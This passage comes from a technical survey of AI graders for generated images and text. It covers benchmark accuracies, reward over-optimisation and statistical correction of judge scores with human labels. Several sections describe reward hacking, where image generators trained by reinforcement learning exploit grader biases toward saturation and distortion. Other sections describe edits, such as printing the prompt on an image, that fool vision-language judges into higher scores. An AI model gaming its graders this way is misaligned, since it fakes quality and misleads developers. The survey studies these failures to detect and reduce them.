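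In *MJ-Bench*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) tested all three types on pairs of images in which one is demonstrably better. The pairs covered alignment with the prompt, safety, image quality and demographic bias. To test image quality, for example, they distorted a hand or blurred the picture. Closed vision-language models were generally best, with GPT-4o ahead on average. The small scoring models beat open vision-language models on alignment and image quality, but vision-language models did better on safety and bias. An expanded edition by Chen, Wen and colleagues (2025) added composition and visualization and reached the same overall conclusions.

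The 2024 edition gives these accuracies, leaving out pairs on which the grader saw a tie:

| Grader | Alignment | Safety | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59.5% | 33.3% | 68.4% |
| PickScore | 64.6% | 42.2% | 89.6% |
| HPS-v2.1 | 70.1% | 41.3% | 93.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 60.3% | 45.6% | 62.5% |
| InternVL-Chat-1.5 | 67.6% | 60.0% | 65.1% |
| Gemini Ultra | 69.0% | 95.1% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 100.0% | 98.7% |

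CLIP, PickScore and HPS-v2.1 chose the unsafe image more often than the safe one, which is unsurprising because they were trained to match images to prompts or predict which image people like. GPT-4o's perfect safety score overstates its ability to tell safe images from unsafe ones. It gave both images the same score in about 65% of pairs, so its accuracy drops to 35.3% when ties count as errors. HPS-v2.1 also loses its lead on alignment under that rule, since its accuracy falls to 47.3% while Gemini Ultra's falls only to 67.2%.

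The result on bias is the weakest. The benchmark tests whether a grader gives the same score to images of people of different ages, races and genders in the same occupation, so a grader that gave every image the same score would get a perfect result. LLaVA-1.5-7B had the highest share of equal scores, at 83.7%, but was close to guessing on the other three perspectives. A small aesthetic scorer did best on another measure, how widely the scores spread around their average.

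The small scorers have since lost their advantage over open judges. In Hu and colleagues' tests on the text-to-image pairs of Multimodal RewardBench 2, CLIPScore scored 51.0%, HPSv2 54.7% and PickScore 58.6%, while the open judge Qwen3-VL-32B scored 64.1%. They suggest that many of these reward models were trained on images from much older generators and judge images from newer ones poorly. Training on human choices still helps when the starting model is the same. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 50.4% as a prompted judge, and UnifiedReward, which builds on it, scored 59.8%.

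### Raising the score without improving the image

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, changed images in ways that should not affect how well they match the prompt. They started with 500 images from DALL-E 3, many of which deliberately departed from the prompt. They then made eight kinds of change:

- drawing boxes around the main objects
- printing the whole instruction on the image
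- printing one keyword from it
- printing the words "Reference Image"
- adding black borders
- raising the brightness
- changing the contrast through gamma correction
- applying a beauty filter to people

Eight judges scored how well the images matched their prompts before and after the changes. Printing the instruction on the image raised every judge's average score in all five image categories. The table shows the range across categories for five of the judges. Boxes were not tested on outdoor scenes.

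| Judge | Instruction printed on the image | Boxes around objects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +4.0% to +7.0% | −1.5% to +18.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | +3.0% to +10.9% | −8.0% to +6.6% |
| GPT-4o | +7.5% to +44.1% | +5.7% to +80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | +5.8% to +12.6% | −6.9% to +5.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | +39.1% to +109.6% | −5.8% to +28.4% |

The largest percentage increases partly reflect low starting scores. GPT-4o's 80.2% increase, for example, was a rise from 1.14 to 2.05 for indoor scenes with boxes. Brightness, contrast and borders usually changed the average by less than 10%.

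Hwang and colleagues conclude that judges are vulnerable to all these kinds of change, but the evidence for some of them is weak. They count a change as successful if it raises a judge's average score in a category by any amount. By that standard, 22 of 34 combinations succeeded for GPT-4o mini, when chance alone would produce about 17. The beauty filter raised the scores of four judges and lowered those of the other four, so the judges showed no general preference for filtered faces. The evidence for the printed instruction is much stronger because its effect was always in the same direction.

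*MM-JudgeBias* found that printed words had little effect on judges of text answers, but its measure ignores the direction of the change, so it can hide a small, consistent rise.

The printed text and other changes also helped images win in pairwise grading. Hwang and colleagues generated a second image for each prompt and had GPT-4.1 mini compare it with the first in both orders. In four of the five categories, the first set won more often than the second only after the researchers altered it. Telling the judge to disregard superficial changes barely helped. For example, it reduced the rise from black borders from 10.4% to 10.1%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 7.4%.

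### How selection turns a bias into a worse image

Choosing the images that a grader scores highest can favour features it overrates, even when no one has altered the images, as with the invented park names. The effect on quality depends on N, the number of candidate images.

Suppose a generator produces three kinds of image:

| Kind of image | Share | Human rating | Grader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
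| Ordinary | 80% | 5 | 5 |
| Good | 18% | 8 | 8 |
| Over-saturated | 2% | 3 | 9 |

The grader is right about 98% of the images. Best-of-N selection returns an over-saturated image whenever at least one is among the N candidates, which has probability 1 − 0.98^N. It returns an ordinary image only if all N are ordinary, which has probability 0.8^N. The averages for the selected image are then:

| N | Grader's score | Human rating |
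|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| 8 | 7.6 | 6.8 |
| 16 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| 64 | 8.7 | 4.4 |
| 256 | 9.0 | 3.0 |

At first, selection mostly replaces ordinary images with good ones, so the human rating and the grader's score both rise. The human rating peaks at N = 9 and then falls, while the grader's score keeps rising. With 64 candidates, people would rate the selected image lower than one picked at random. This is called over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023), a study of text models, is the standard reference for measuring its curve.

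Reinforcement learning can follow the same curve as the number of training steps increases, rather than N. It can also go further by making the generator produce more over-saturated images.

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) uses the term *reward hacking* for cases where scores rise but people find the images worse. It notes that stopping training early avoids the collapse but does not remove its cause. In the example, stopping early corresponds to choosing N = 9, and finding that point takes human ratings because the grader's score does not show where to stop.

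### What happened when researchers trained image generators

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro-1B separately on three rewards. HPS predicts human preference, Grounding DINO detects whether the requested objects are present, and ORM, a fine-tuned vision-language model, checks whether the image matches the prompt. Most runs lasted about 3,000 steps.

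Training on HPS raised the HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered the scores for including the right objects and matching the prompt. The images became vivid, over-saturated and unrealistic, and the run's scores began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM also raised the reward but lowered the preference and aesthetic scores, and the images became plain scenes with an object in the centre.

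Every reward also led to distorted objects, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To see whether the graders could have prevented this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one distorted image and one undistorted. HPS preferred the undistorted image in 53% of pairs. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, and equal scores give the generator no training signal to avoid the distortion.

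The researchers then prompted Qwen2.5-VL-7B to say whether an image contains unrealistic faults, and used the probability of "no" as an extra reward. They refined the prompt automatically with about 200 labelled images. This grader, ArtifactReward, gave the image without such faults the higher score in 80% of the pairs. The table shows the trained generators' results on WISE, an automated benchmark.

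| Training reward | Consistency with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 |
| Both, with ArtifactReward | 0.334 | 0.577 | 0.521 |

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that training made the images less realistic, since every reward raised realism above the untrained generator's. The starting model may have been weak enough for training to improve most images while adding new faults to some. The benchmark's grader may also have missed the faults, as the other graders did. Ratings from people who didn't know which generator made each image would help settle the question.

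*Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes a similar collapse. With HPSv2 as the grader, scores kept rising, but the images became severely over-saturated around step 160. With UnifiedReward, scores rose quickly while the images drifted towards an unnatural dark style. This difference is consistent with each generator learning its own grader's biases.

### Penalties, mixed rewards and pairwise rewards

The penalty for moving away from the original model is usually β × KL, where KL measures how much the model's output probabilities have changed and β sets the penalty's strength. If training finds the best trade-off, the new probability of each kind of image is proportional to

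original probability × e^(score / β).

In the example with three kinds of image, the average human rating starts at 5.5. It rises to 6.0 with β = 3 and 6.6 with β = 1, then falls to 5.7 with β = 0.5 and 3.7 with β = 0.25. A suitable penalty therefore preserves much of the gain, but the grader still overrates saturation, and a developer needs human ratings to choose β.

Direct evidence on how well such penalties work for images is limited. Flow-GRPO, a widely used training method, includes one. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) compares Flow-GRPO with a method that keeps updating the grader during training, so that the generator can't exploit the same weakness for long. With PickScore as the reward, the newer method's images beat Flow-GRPO's in 70% of comparisons on image quality. If Flow-GRPO ran with its usual penalty, the penalty left considerable room for improvement. Training on PickScore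 still tended to reduce image quality even when the grader was updated.

Mixing rewards, like averaging judges, helps only when the graders make different mistakes. If a second grader in the example gave over-saturated images their human rating of 3, their average score would be 6, below the 8 for good images. Selection would then pick a good image whenever there was one. If the second grader also gave them 9, nothing would change. Hong and colleagues' results show both cases. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO made training more stable and gave better consistency and realism than either reward alone, but the images still looked saturated and contained distorted objects, which both graders tend to miss. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism further but lowered aesthetics somewhat.

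The training algorithm GRPO generates several images for a prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Four images with scores of 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303 therefore get adjusted rewards of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as if they had scored 1, 2, 3 and 4, so tiny differences that may mean nothing affect the training as strongly as large ones. *Pref-GRPO* instead has a grader compare the images in pairs and rewards each image for its share of wins, which spreads the rewards more widely within the group.

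A wider spread of rewards can't fully explain any benefit, because the algorithm divides by the spread. If the comparisons put the four images in the same order as the scores did, their shares of wins are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the adjusted rewards are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Pairwise rewards help only if the comparisons order the images better than the scores did, which they may well do when the scores differ mainly by noise. A grader that reliably prefers saturated images will reward them whether it scores images or compares them.

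### Does benchmark accuracy predict useful selection?

Developers choosing a grader usually have only its benchmark accuracy to go by. Hu and colleagues tested whether that accuracy predicts how well a grader selects outputs. For each of four tasks, two models generated eight candidates per prompt, and seven prompted judges each picked a winner through a knockout tournament. The researchers scored the winners with the standard metrics from four other benchmarks. For every task and model, the correlation between a judge's accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2 and the quality of its selections was above 0.8. When GPT-5 picked the winners, the score of the image generator FLUX rose from 73% to 79%, and GPT-4o's accuracy on visual reasoning rose from 32% to 45%.

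Li, Fan and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for their small scoring layers on top of Qwen3-VL. In eight tests where each scorer picked one of 16 answers or captions, benchmark accuracy did not predict which scorer would pick better. The scorer built on the 8B model had better benchmark accuracy than the one built on the 2B model, but on hard questions about photographs it picked a correct answer 74.0% of the time, compared with 77.6% for the 2B scorer. Choosing by the untrained model's own probabilities gave 76.0%.

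They also trained two scorers on different parts of the same set of edited captions. The two were almost equal on the trainable categories of Multimodal RewardBench, at 59.7% and 60.3%, so a developer looking only at that benchmark would have no reason to prefer either. On the hallucination pairs in VL-RewardBench, the same two scorers got 72.0% and 78.4%.

In a further experiment, a new scorer was less accurate on a benchmark than the one it replaced but more useful for selecting captions. The team trained it on the outputs of the models it would later have to choose between, using simple programs to label which outputs were right. Its VL-RewardBench accuracy was 61.5%, compared with 67.9% for the scorer it replaced. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object was 5.1 percentage points lower among those it selected than among those the models write by default. The earlier scorers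 had not improved on the default captions. Part of the gain comes from using the same program to label the training data and to measure the result, and that program only checks for a fixed list of objects.

The pattern was similar for generated images. Li, Fan and colleagues had scorers pick one of 12 images for each of 160 difficult prompts, then checked the picks with an object detector. Random picks passed 76.5% of the time. The 2B scorer trained on edited captions did 6.5 points worse. An 8B scorer trained on labelled images from the generator did 5.4 points better, though the uncertainty range for that gain is 0.5 to 10.3 points.

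*MJ-Bench* offers a third test, this time with human ratings. Chen, Du and colleagues trained copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on feedback from six graders and had people rank the resulting images. Kendall's tau between benchmark accuracy and human ranking was 0.73 for safety and 0.20 for alignment when ties were excluded from accuracy. When ties counted as errors, it was 0.20 for safety and −0.07 for alignment. Six graders are too few for precise estimates, but benchmark accuracy clearly did not reliably predict the human rankings for alignment.

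The training method also mattered. With Claude 3 Opus as the grader, training on a fixed set of labelled pairs produced images with an average rank of 3.00, where 1 is best. Generating and scoring new images during training led to an average rank of 5.17. With GPT-4o as the grader, the ranks were almost the same, 2.20 and 2.28. A method that keeps producing new images has more chances to find a grader's errors, which may be why it did so much worse with Claude 3 Opus, the weaker grader.

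### What could reconcile the results

Hu and colleagues tested complete vision-language models of varying ability as judges, and a more capable model tends to be better at both the benchmark and the selection, whereas most of the scorers that Li, Fan and colleagues compared have similar accuracies and differ mainly in their training pairs. A benchmark that separates strong judges from weak ones can still fail to rank judges that score within a few points of each other.

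The studies also differ in how closely the benchmark matches the selection task. In the study by Hu and colleagues, each selection task corresponds to one of the benchmark's tasks, and more than half of the benchmark's pairs compare two outputs from the same model, as best-of-N selection does. Li, Fan and colleagues used benchmarks that mostly compare outputs from other models. Their scorers' success at spotting inserted errors was little evidence that they could select the best caption. They ranked a caption above a copy with one false detail at least 93% of the time, but they couldn't tell which of 16 real captions was the most accurate.

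Some of the disagreement may also come from how each team measured success. Hu and colleagues left GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 out of the correlation because those models often serve as evaluators, which reduces the risk that a judge grades its own choices. But if the metrics rely on other models, they may share biases with the judges, and the correlation would partly reflect agreement between models. The caption measure used by Li, Fan and colleagues avoids this but rewards a caption for mentioning fewer objects. The correlations are also uncertain, because with seven judges a single correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.97. Similar results in all eight combinations of task and model make a value near zero unlikely, although all eight come from the same seven judges.

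Researchers could separate these explanations by running both kinds of grader on the same sets of candidates and having people rate the selections. A developer choosing among a few graders for one model needs only a smaller test, in which each grader picks from that model's candidates and people compare the picks with random ones. Repeating the test at N = 4, 16 and 64 would also show whether selecting from more candidates has begun to make the outputs worse.

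## Correcting average scores with human labels

Suppose a judge passes 70% of a system's outputs. The developer wants to know what share people would pass, but can't pay them to check every output. People label a small *calibration set* that the judge also grades, and the developer uses the differences between their labels and the judge's grades to correct the judge's average. Both of the common methods treat the human labels as the truth, so disagreement among annotators limits these methods too. They correct only the average and leave individual verdicts unchanged.

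### Two ways to correct a pass rate

Call an output good if people would pass it. A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of good outputs that it passes, and its *specificity* is the share of bad outputs that it fails. If θ is the share of good outputs, then

judge's pass rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the first correction:

θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

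If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6, a pass rate of 70% is corrected to (0.7 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for judges. The denominator is the same J that determines how much random grader errors slow reinforcement learning. If J is zero, the judge passes good and bad outputs equally often, so its pass rate contains no information about θ.

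The second correction, *prediction-powered inference*, subtracts the judge's average error on the calibration set from its average score. Suppose people label 200 outputs and find 120 good and 80 bad. The same judge passes 108 of the good ones and 32 of the bad ones, for a total of 140, or 20 more than people pass. Its average error is +10 percentage points, and subtracting this from the judge's 70% pass rate again gives 60%.

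This method also works for ratings. If the judge's average rating on the calibration set is 4.0 and people's average is 3.4, the developer subtracts 0.6 from the judge's average on all the outputs.

### What has to carry over from the calibration set

The two results match because the calibration set has the same share of good outputs as the outputs being scored. Now suppose the labels come from an older, weaker system, and people passed only 60 of its 200 outputs. The judge passes 54 of the 60 good outputs and 56 of the 140 bad ones, for a total of 110, which is 50 more than people passed. Its average error is therefore +25 points, and prediction-powered inference gives 70% − 25 points = 45%. The first correction still gives 60%, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

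Prediction-powered inference assumes that the judge's average error is the same on the calibration set as on the outputs being scored. The first correction assumes instead that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both. Sensitivity and specificity can match while the average error differs, because the average error also depends on the share of bad outputs in each set. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations that changed only the share of good outputs in the calibration set. Both assumptions hold if the calibration set is a random sample of the outputs being scored.

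The first correction fails when the judge's error rates change. Suppose the new system's bad outputs contain more plausible invented details, so the judge's specificity on them is 0.4 instead of 0.6. If 60% of the outputs are good, the judge passes 78%. Correcting this with the old error rates gives 76%, which is 16 points too high. Subtracting the old average error of 10 points gives 68%, which is 8 points too high. The first correction's error is twice as large because it divides by J, which is 0.5 here.

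A judge's error rates can also differ between kinds of prompt. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in a statistical model of its verdicts. An extension lets these rates vary between groups of outputs. This helps when the mix of prompts changes, but each group needs enough human labels to estimate its rates.

### Reusing error rates to compare two systems

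The first correction is attractive because a developer could measure the judge's error rates once and apply them to every new system. But if two systems get the same error rates, the corrected difference between them is

corrected difference = difference in the judge's pass rates / J.

For any judge better than chance, this can't change which system is ahead. It only makes the gap larger.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compares two ways of getting an image from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The first uses a vision-language model to pick the best of 16 images. The second generates a single image with a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning. People checked one image of each kind for 398 prompts and judged 70.4% of the best-of-16 picks correct, compared with 75.9% of the images from the trained model.

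Two automated graders checked the same images. One was Qwen3-VL-8B, and the other used an object detector with a colour check. The third column below applies the error rates measured on the trained model's images to both systems.

| Grader | Best-of-16 minus trained model, uncorrected | After correction with shared error rates | According to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.5 points | +0.7 points | −5.5 points |
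| Detector-based | −10.8 points | about −13 points | −5.5 points |

The shared correction makes both comparisons slightly worse because each grader's error rates differ between the two systems. Qwen3-VL-8B passes 34.7% of the wrong best-of-16 picks but only 18.8% of the trained model's wrong images. According to Bhatnagar, this is because a vision-language model chose the picks, so the wrong ones tend to have faults that such models miss. The detector-based grader instead favors the trained model, passing 89.7% of its correct images but only 78.9% of the correct picks. The trained model had learned from a similar detector.

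A developer who uses best-of-N selection should therefore collect calibration labels on the selected outputs, because labels on random outputs from the same model would not reflect how selection changes the error rates.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case in text. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges' raw scores put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting the scores with error rates shared between the two models increased these deficits to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero.

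Measuring each model's error rates separately removed the false certainty, but one judge's interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels got the direction right but put Gemma about 14 or 15 points ahead. The judges' J was only 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's answers, so their verdicts contained little information for a correction to use.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, the difference in J between systems, and confidence intervals for both. A large difference is a clear warning against using a shared correction, but a small one is only weak evidence that the correction is safe. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind a model that was practically its equal.

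Two systems can have the same J and need different corrections. Suppose 60% of each system's outputs are good. On the first system, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6, so it passes 70% of outputs. On the second, it has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.8, so it passes 50%. J is 0.5 in both cases, but correcting the second system's pass rate with the first system's error rates would give an estimate of 20% instead of 60%. Evaluators should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately. Fiedler's list of figures to report includes both.

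### How much precision the judge adds

A corrected estimate still contains sampling error. With a random calibration set, the variance of plain prediction-powered inference is

variance = p(1 − p) / n + v / m,

where p is the judge's pass rate, n is the number of outputs that only the judge graded, m is the number that people labelled, and v is the variance of the judge's error on a single output.

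In the first example, the judge wrongly passes 16% of all outputs, for an error of +1, and wrongly fails 6%, for an error of −1. The average error is 0.10, so v = 0.16 + 0.06 − 0.10² = 0.21. With 10,000 judged outputs and 200 labelled ones,

variance = 0.21 / 10,000 + 0.21 / 200 = 0.00107.

The standard error is the square root of this variance, or 3.3 percentage points. The 200 human labels alone would give a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 / 200 = 0.0012 and a standard error of 3.5 points. Adding the judge reduces the standard error so little because the judge's error varies almost as much from output to output (variance 0.21) as the human verdict does (0.24). Judging a million outputs instead of 10,000 would reduce the standard error only to 3.2 points.

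The first correction has a different variance:

variance = [p(1 − p) / n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁] / J²,

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good outputs in the calibration set. With 80 bad and 120 good outputs, the standard error is 5.6 points, much worse than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues suggest choosing the mix of good and bad calibration outputs to reduce this error. In the example, their rule gives about 92 bad and 108 good outputs, and the standard error falls only to 5.4 points.

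A tuned version of prediction-powered inference does better by giving a weak judge less influence:

estimate = human pass rate on the calibration set + λ × (judge's pass rate on the large set − judge's pass rate on the calibration set).

Suppose people pass 64% of the calibration set, while the judge passes 72% of it and 70% of the large set. The judge's higher pass rate on the calibration set suggests that its items are slightly better than those in the large set. The plain method, with λ = 1, therefore subtracts the full 2-point difference from the human pass rate and gives 62%. With λ = 0, the judge has no effect and the estimate stays at 64%.

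The best λ depends on how much a pass from the judge raises the chance that people would pass the output. In the running example, people would pass 77% of the outputs that the judge passes and 20% of those it fails. The best λ is about the difference, 0.57, which becomes 0.56 after adjusting for the size of the large set. With this λ, the standard error is 2.9 points.

The table adds a hypothetical better judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.9. It also shows how many human labels would give the same precision without a judge.

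| Method | Standard error, weak judge | Equivalent human labels | Standard error, better judge | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | 3.5 points | 200 | 3.5 points | 200 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 5.6 points | 80 | 2.2 points | 500 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.3 points | 220 | 1.9 points | 640 |
| Tuned version | 2.9 points | 280 | 1.9 points | 700 |

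The better judge makes all three methods worthwhile, and the choice between them matters less.

### When the judge is worth using

Lee and colleagues derive when the first correction works better than using the same human labels to estimate the pass rate directly. With unlimited judged outputs, a large calibration set, and equal sensitivity and specificity, both rates must be above about 85%. Even when both are 90%, the correction works better only if the system's true pass rate is between 17% and 83%.

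None of the seven judges met the condition when placed on this scale using Chatbot Arena votes on Alpaca-13B's answers, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1 mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, which the paper describes as an easier task. In another Chatbot Arena test, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the correction brought the average bias for six models close to zero. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate in 95–99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar strength.

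The first correction is less efficient than the second. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that, with large random samples, plain prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the first correction unless the judge is perfect. They also prove that no standard estimator using the same yes-or-no verdicts is more efficient than the tuned version of prediction-powered inference.

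They tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each comparison had 414 to 494 pairs, and a random tenth served as the calibration set. Across 1,000 random splits, the average widths of the 90% intervals were:

| Method | Width of the interval |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity | 76–96 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 35–44 points |
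| Tuned version | 27–30 points |

The raw scores were worse than imprecise. In some comparisons, their intervals never contained the true win rate.

Even so, using the judges seems to have saved few human labels, if any. Without a judge, the 41 to 49 human labels in each calibration set would give a 90% interval about 24 to 26 points wide by the textbook formula. In large samples, the tuned method should be at least as precise as human labels alone, but here it has to estimate λ and its own variance from very few labels. These judges also had J values of only 0.14 to 0.46, so they could improve precision only a little.

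Lee et al. and Chen et al. recommend different methods largely because they assume different calibration sets. Tuned prediction-powered inference is the better choice for a developer who can label a random sample of the outputs being scored. If the only labels come from another dataset with a different share of good outputs, the first correction is safer, provided a small check on the new outputs shows similar error rates.

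### A limit on label savings for strong systems

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on what a judge can save, however many outputs it grades. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts and people's. With randomly sampled labels, no unbiased method can make each human label worth more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. For the weak judge in the example, ρ² is 0.29, so 200 labels can do the work of at most 280.

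Their main theorem shows that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with people on at least half of the outputs, but no more often than the system is right. Such a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

Even a judge that usually agrees with people is subject to this limit. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 agrees with them 90% of the time. If 60% of a system's outputs are good, combining this judge's scores with 200 human labels could give an estimate as precise as one from about 540 human labels alone. If 90% are good, the equivalent is only about 330 labels. Out of 1,000 outputs from the stronger system, the judge fails 90 of the 900 good ones and 90 of the 100 bad ones, so only half of its fail verdicts are correct.

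Raw scores can be even more misleading for strong systems. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its answers serve as the answer key. Systems A and B both get those 80 right, and of the other 20, A gets 5 right and B gets 15. On those 20 questions, the judge marks correct answers as wrong and wrong answers as correct. A therefore scores 95 and B scores 85, although their true scores are 85 and 95.

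In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and on MT-Bench, the best possible saving with yes-or-no verdicts stayed below a factor of two, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead helped somewhat, but the factor stayed below two for systems stronger than the judge.

The theorem assumes that grading is about as hard as answering. When grading is easier, a judge can further reduce the number of human labels needed. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system it grades, for example, the limit on this reduction rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. Checking an image for a missing bicycle may be easier than drawing the image correctly, since a model that can't reliably draw two bicycles may still be able to count them.

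When two systems are closely matched, the win rate is near 50%, and most judges agree with people more often than that, so the theorem doesn't apply. The formula for ρ still does. If the judge is equally accurate whichever system people prefer, ρ² is (2 × accuracy − 1)². Gemini 3 Pro reached 75–80% accuracy on the deliberately hard pairs of Multimodal RewardBench 2. At that accuracy, each human label is worth at most 1.3 to 1.6 labels used without the judge. Doubling the value of each label would require an accuracy of about 85%.

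### Extending the correction to rankings

Some scores combine several judgments. Precision@4, for example, is the share of a search engine's top four results that are relevant. People label individual results, but each query has only one score, so the correction has to be made per query.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) has the judge give each result a probability of being relevant. With four results, the method then calculates the score for each of the 16 possible combinations of relevant and irrelevant results, and averages these scores, weighting each by the probability of its combination. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the judge's expected precision is 0.6. A plain average of the four probabilities gives the same precision, but other scores may need the full calculation. Tuned prediction-powered inference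 then combines the judge's scores with the human ones.

On a public product-search benchmark with 30 human-labelled queries, adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 points, about as much as labelling 18 more queries would have. The cheaper Claude 3 Haiku reduced it to 3.86. Judging 3,000 queries worked nearly as well as judging 60,000, so most of the $946 spent on Sonnet's judgments was unnecessary.

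Divekar also used the method to rank three versions of a working search system, with 100 human labels that took experts two hours. A live test with customers produced the same order, and the top version raised daily sales by about 4%. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a random ranking of three versions would be right one time in six.

### Use on images

The papers by Lee, Chen, Fiedler, Divekar, Dorner and their colleagues test these corrections on text or simulated data, not images. The formulas need only verdicts, so they apply to images unchanged, but text results can't show how stable a judge's error rates are on images or how many labels the judge would save.

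Some image benchmarks already have the human labels needed for this correction because they collected them to validate their automated judge. *BabyVision* (2026) tests whether models can solve visual puzzles by drawing the answer on the image. It supports its use of Gemini 3 Flash as the judge by reporting that the judge agreed with people on 269 of 280 outputs from one model. If all 11 disagreements went in the same direction, that model's raw score would be off by 3.9 points. The same labels could correct that score, but correcting another model's score would require labels on its own outputs or evidence that the judge's error rates are the same for that model.

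A rough estimate from Bhatnagar's figures is that using Qwen3-VL-8B to judge an unlimited number of images could reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of up to about 1.8 for the best-of-16 picks and 2.5 for the trained model's images. This estimate applies to checking whether an image matches its prompt. The reduction would probably be smaller for judging which of two images people prefer.

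Researchers could test the correction directly on the same data. They could repeatedly draw 100 of the 398 labelled images from each system, correct the judge's average with those labels, and count how often the resulting interval contains the pass rate from the remaining labels. By drawing the calibration images from only one of the two systems, they could also measure how much accuracy a developer loses by reusing one system's labels to correct the other's score.

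## Calibrating individual verdicts to human labels

Correcting a judge's average score doesn't help it choose between responses. Subtracting 0.6 points from every rating leaves the same response on top in best-of-N selection, and it doesn't affect reinforcement learning that compares each score with its group's average. Both depend on how the judge orders responses to the same prompt, so a useful correction has to raise some responses' scores relative to others.

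### Calibration and accuracy

A judge has good *probability calibration* if its probabilities match how often people agree with it. When it gives response A an 80% chance of being preferred, people should prefer A in about 80% of such cases. Accuracy only measures how often people prefer the response with the higher probability.

A judge's accuracy and calibration are separate properties. If the preferred response comes first in half of the pairs, a judge that always gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them. A judge that picks the preferred response in 80% of pairs but always gives its pick a 99% chance is fairly accurate but badly calibrated. Replacing the 99% with 80% would fix its calibration without changing any verdicts.

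Likewise, a correction that turns scores into better probabilities can't change which of N responses ranks first if it always gives a higher score a higher probability. But a developer can still use the probabilities to decide which pairs to send to people, such as those near 50%, or train a reward model on "80% for A" instead of just "A is better".

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, measure calibration separately for each possible verdict, such as "A wins" or "tie". They sort the predicted probabilities into ten equal groups and compare the average prediction in each group with how often people gave that verdict. Because calibration is an average over many pairs, well-calibrated scores can still have position bias relative to people, although the paper says they are free of it by definition. Suppose a judge gives the first response 70% on 200 pairs.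 On 100 of them, it would give 70% to whichever response came first, and people prefer the first response in 50. On the other 100, people prefer the first response in 90. People therefore prefer the first response in 140 of the 200 pairs, or exactly 70%, so the scores are calibrated even though order decides half of the verdicts.

The format of the human labels limits what a judge can be calibrated to. Zhang, Meng and colleagues prove that labels from annotators who had to pick a winner can't show how often people see a tie. If 60% pick A, perhaps nobody saw a tie, or half did and split 60 to 40 when forced to choose.

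### Which biases can be removed without people?

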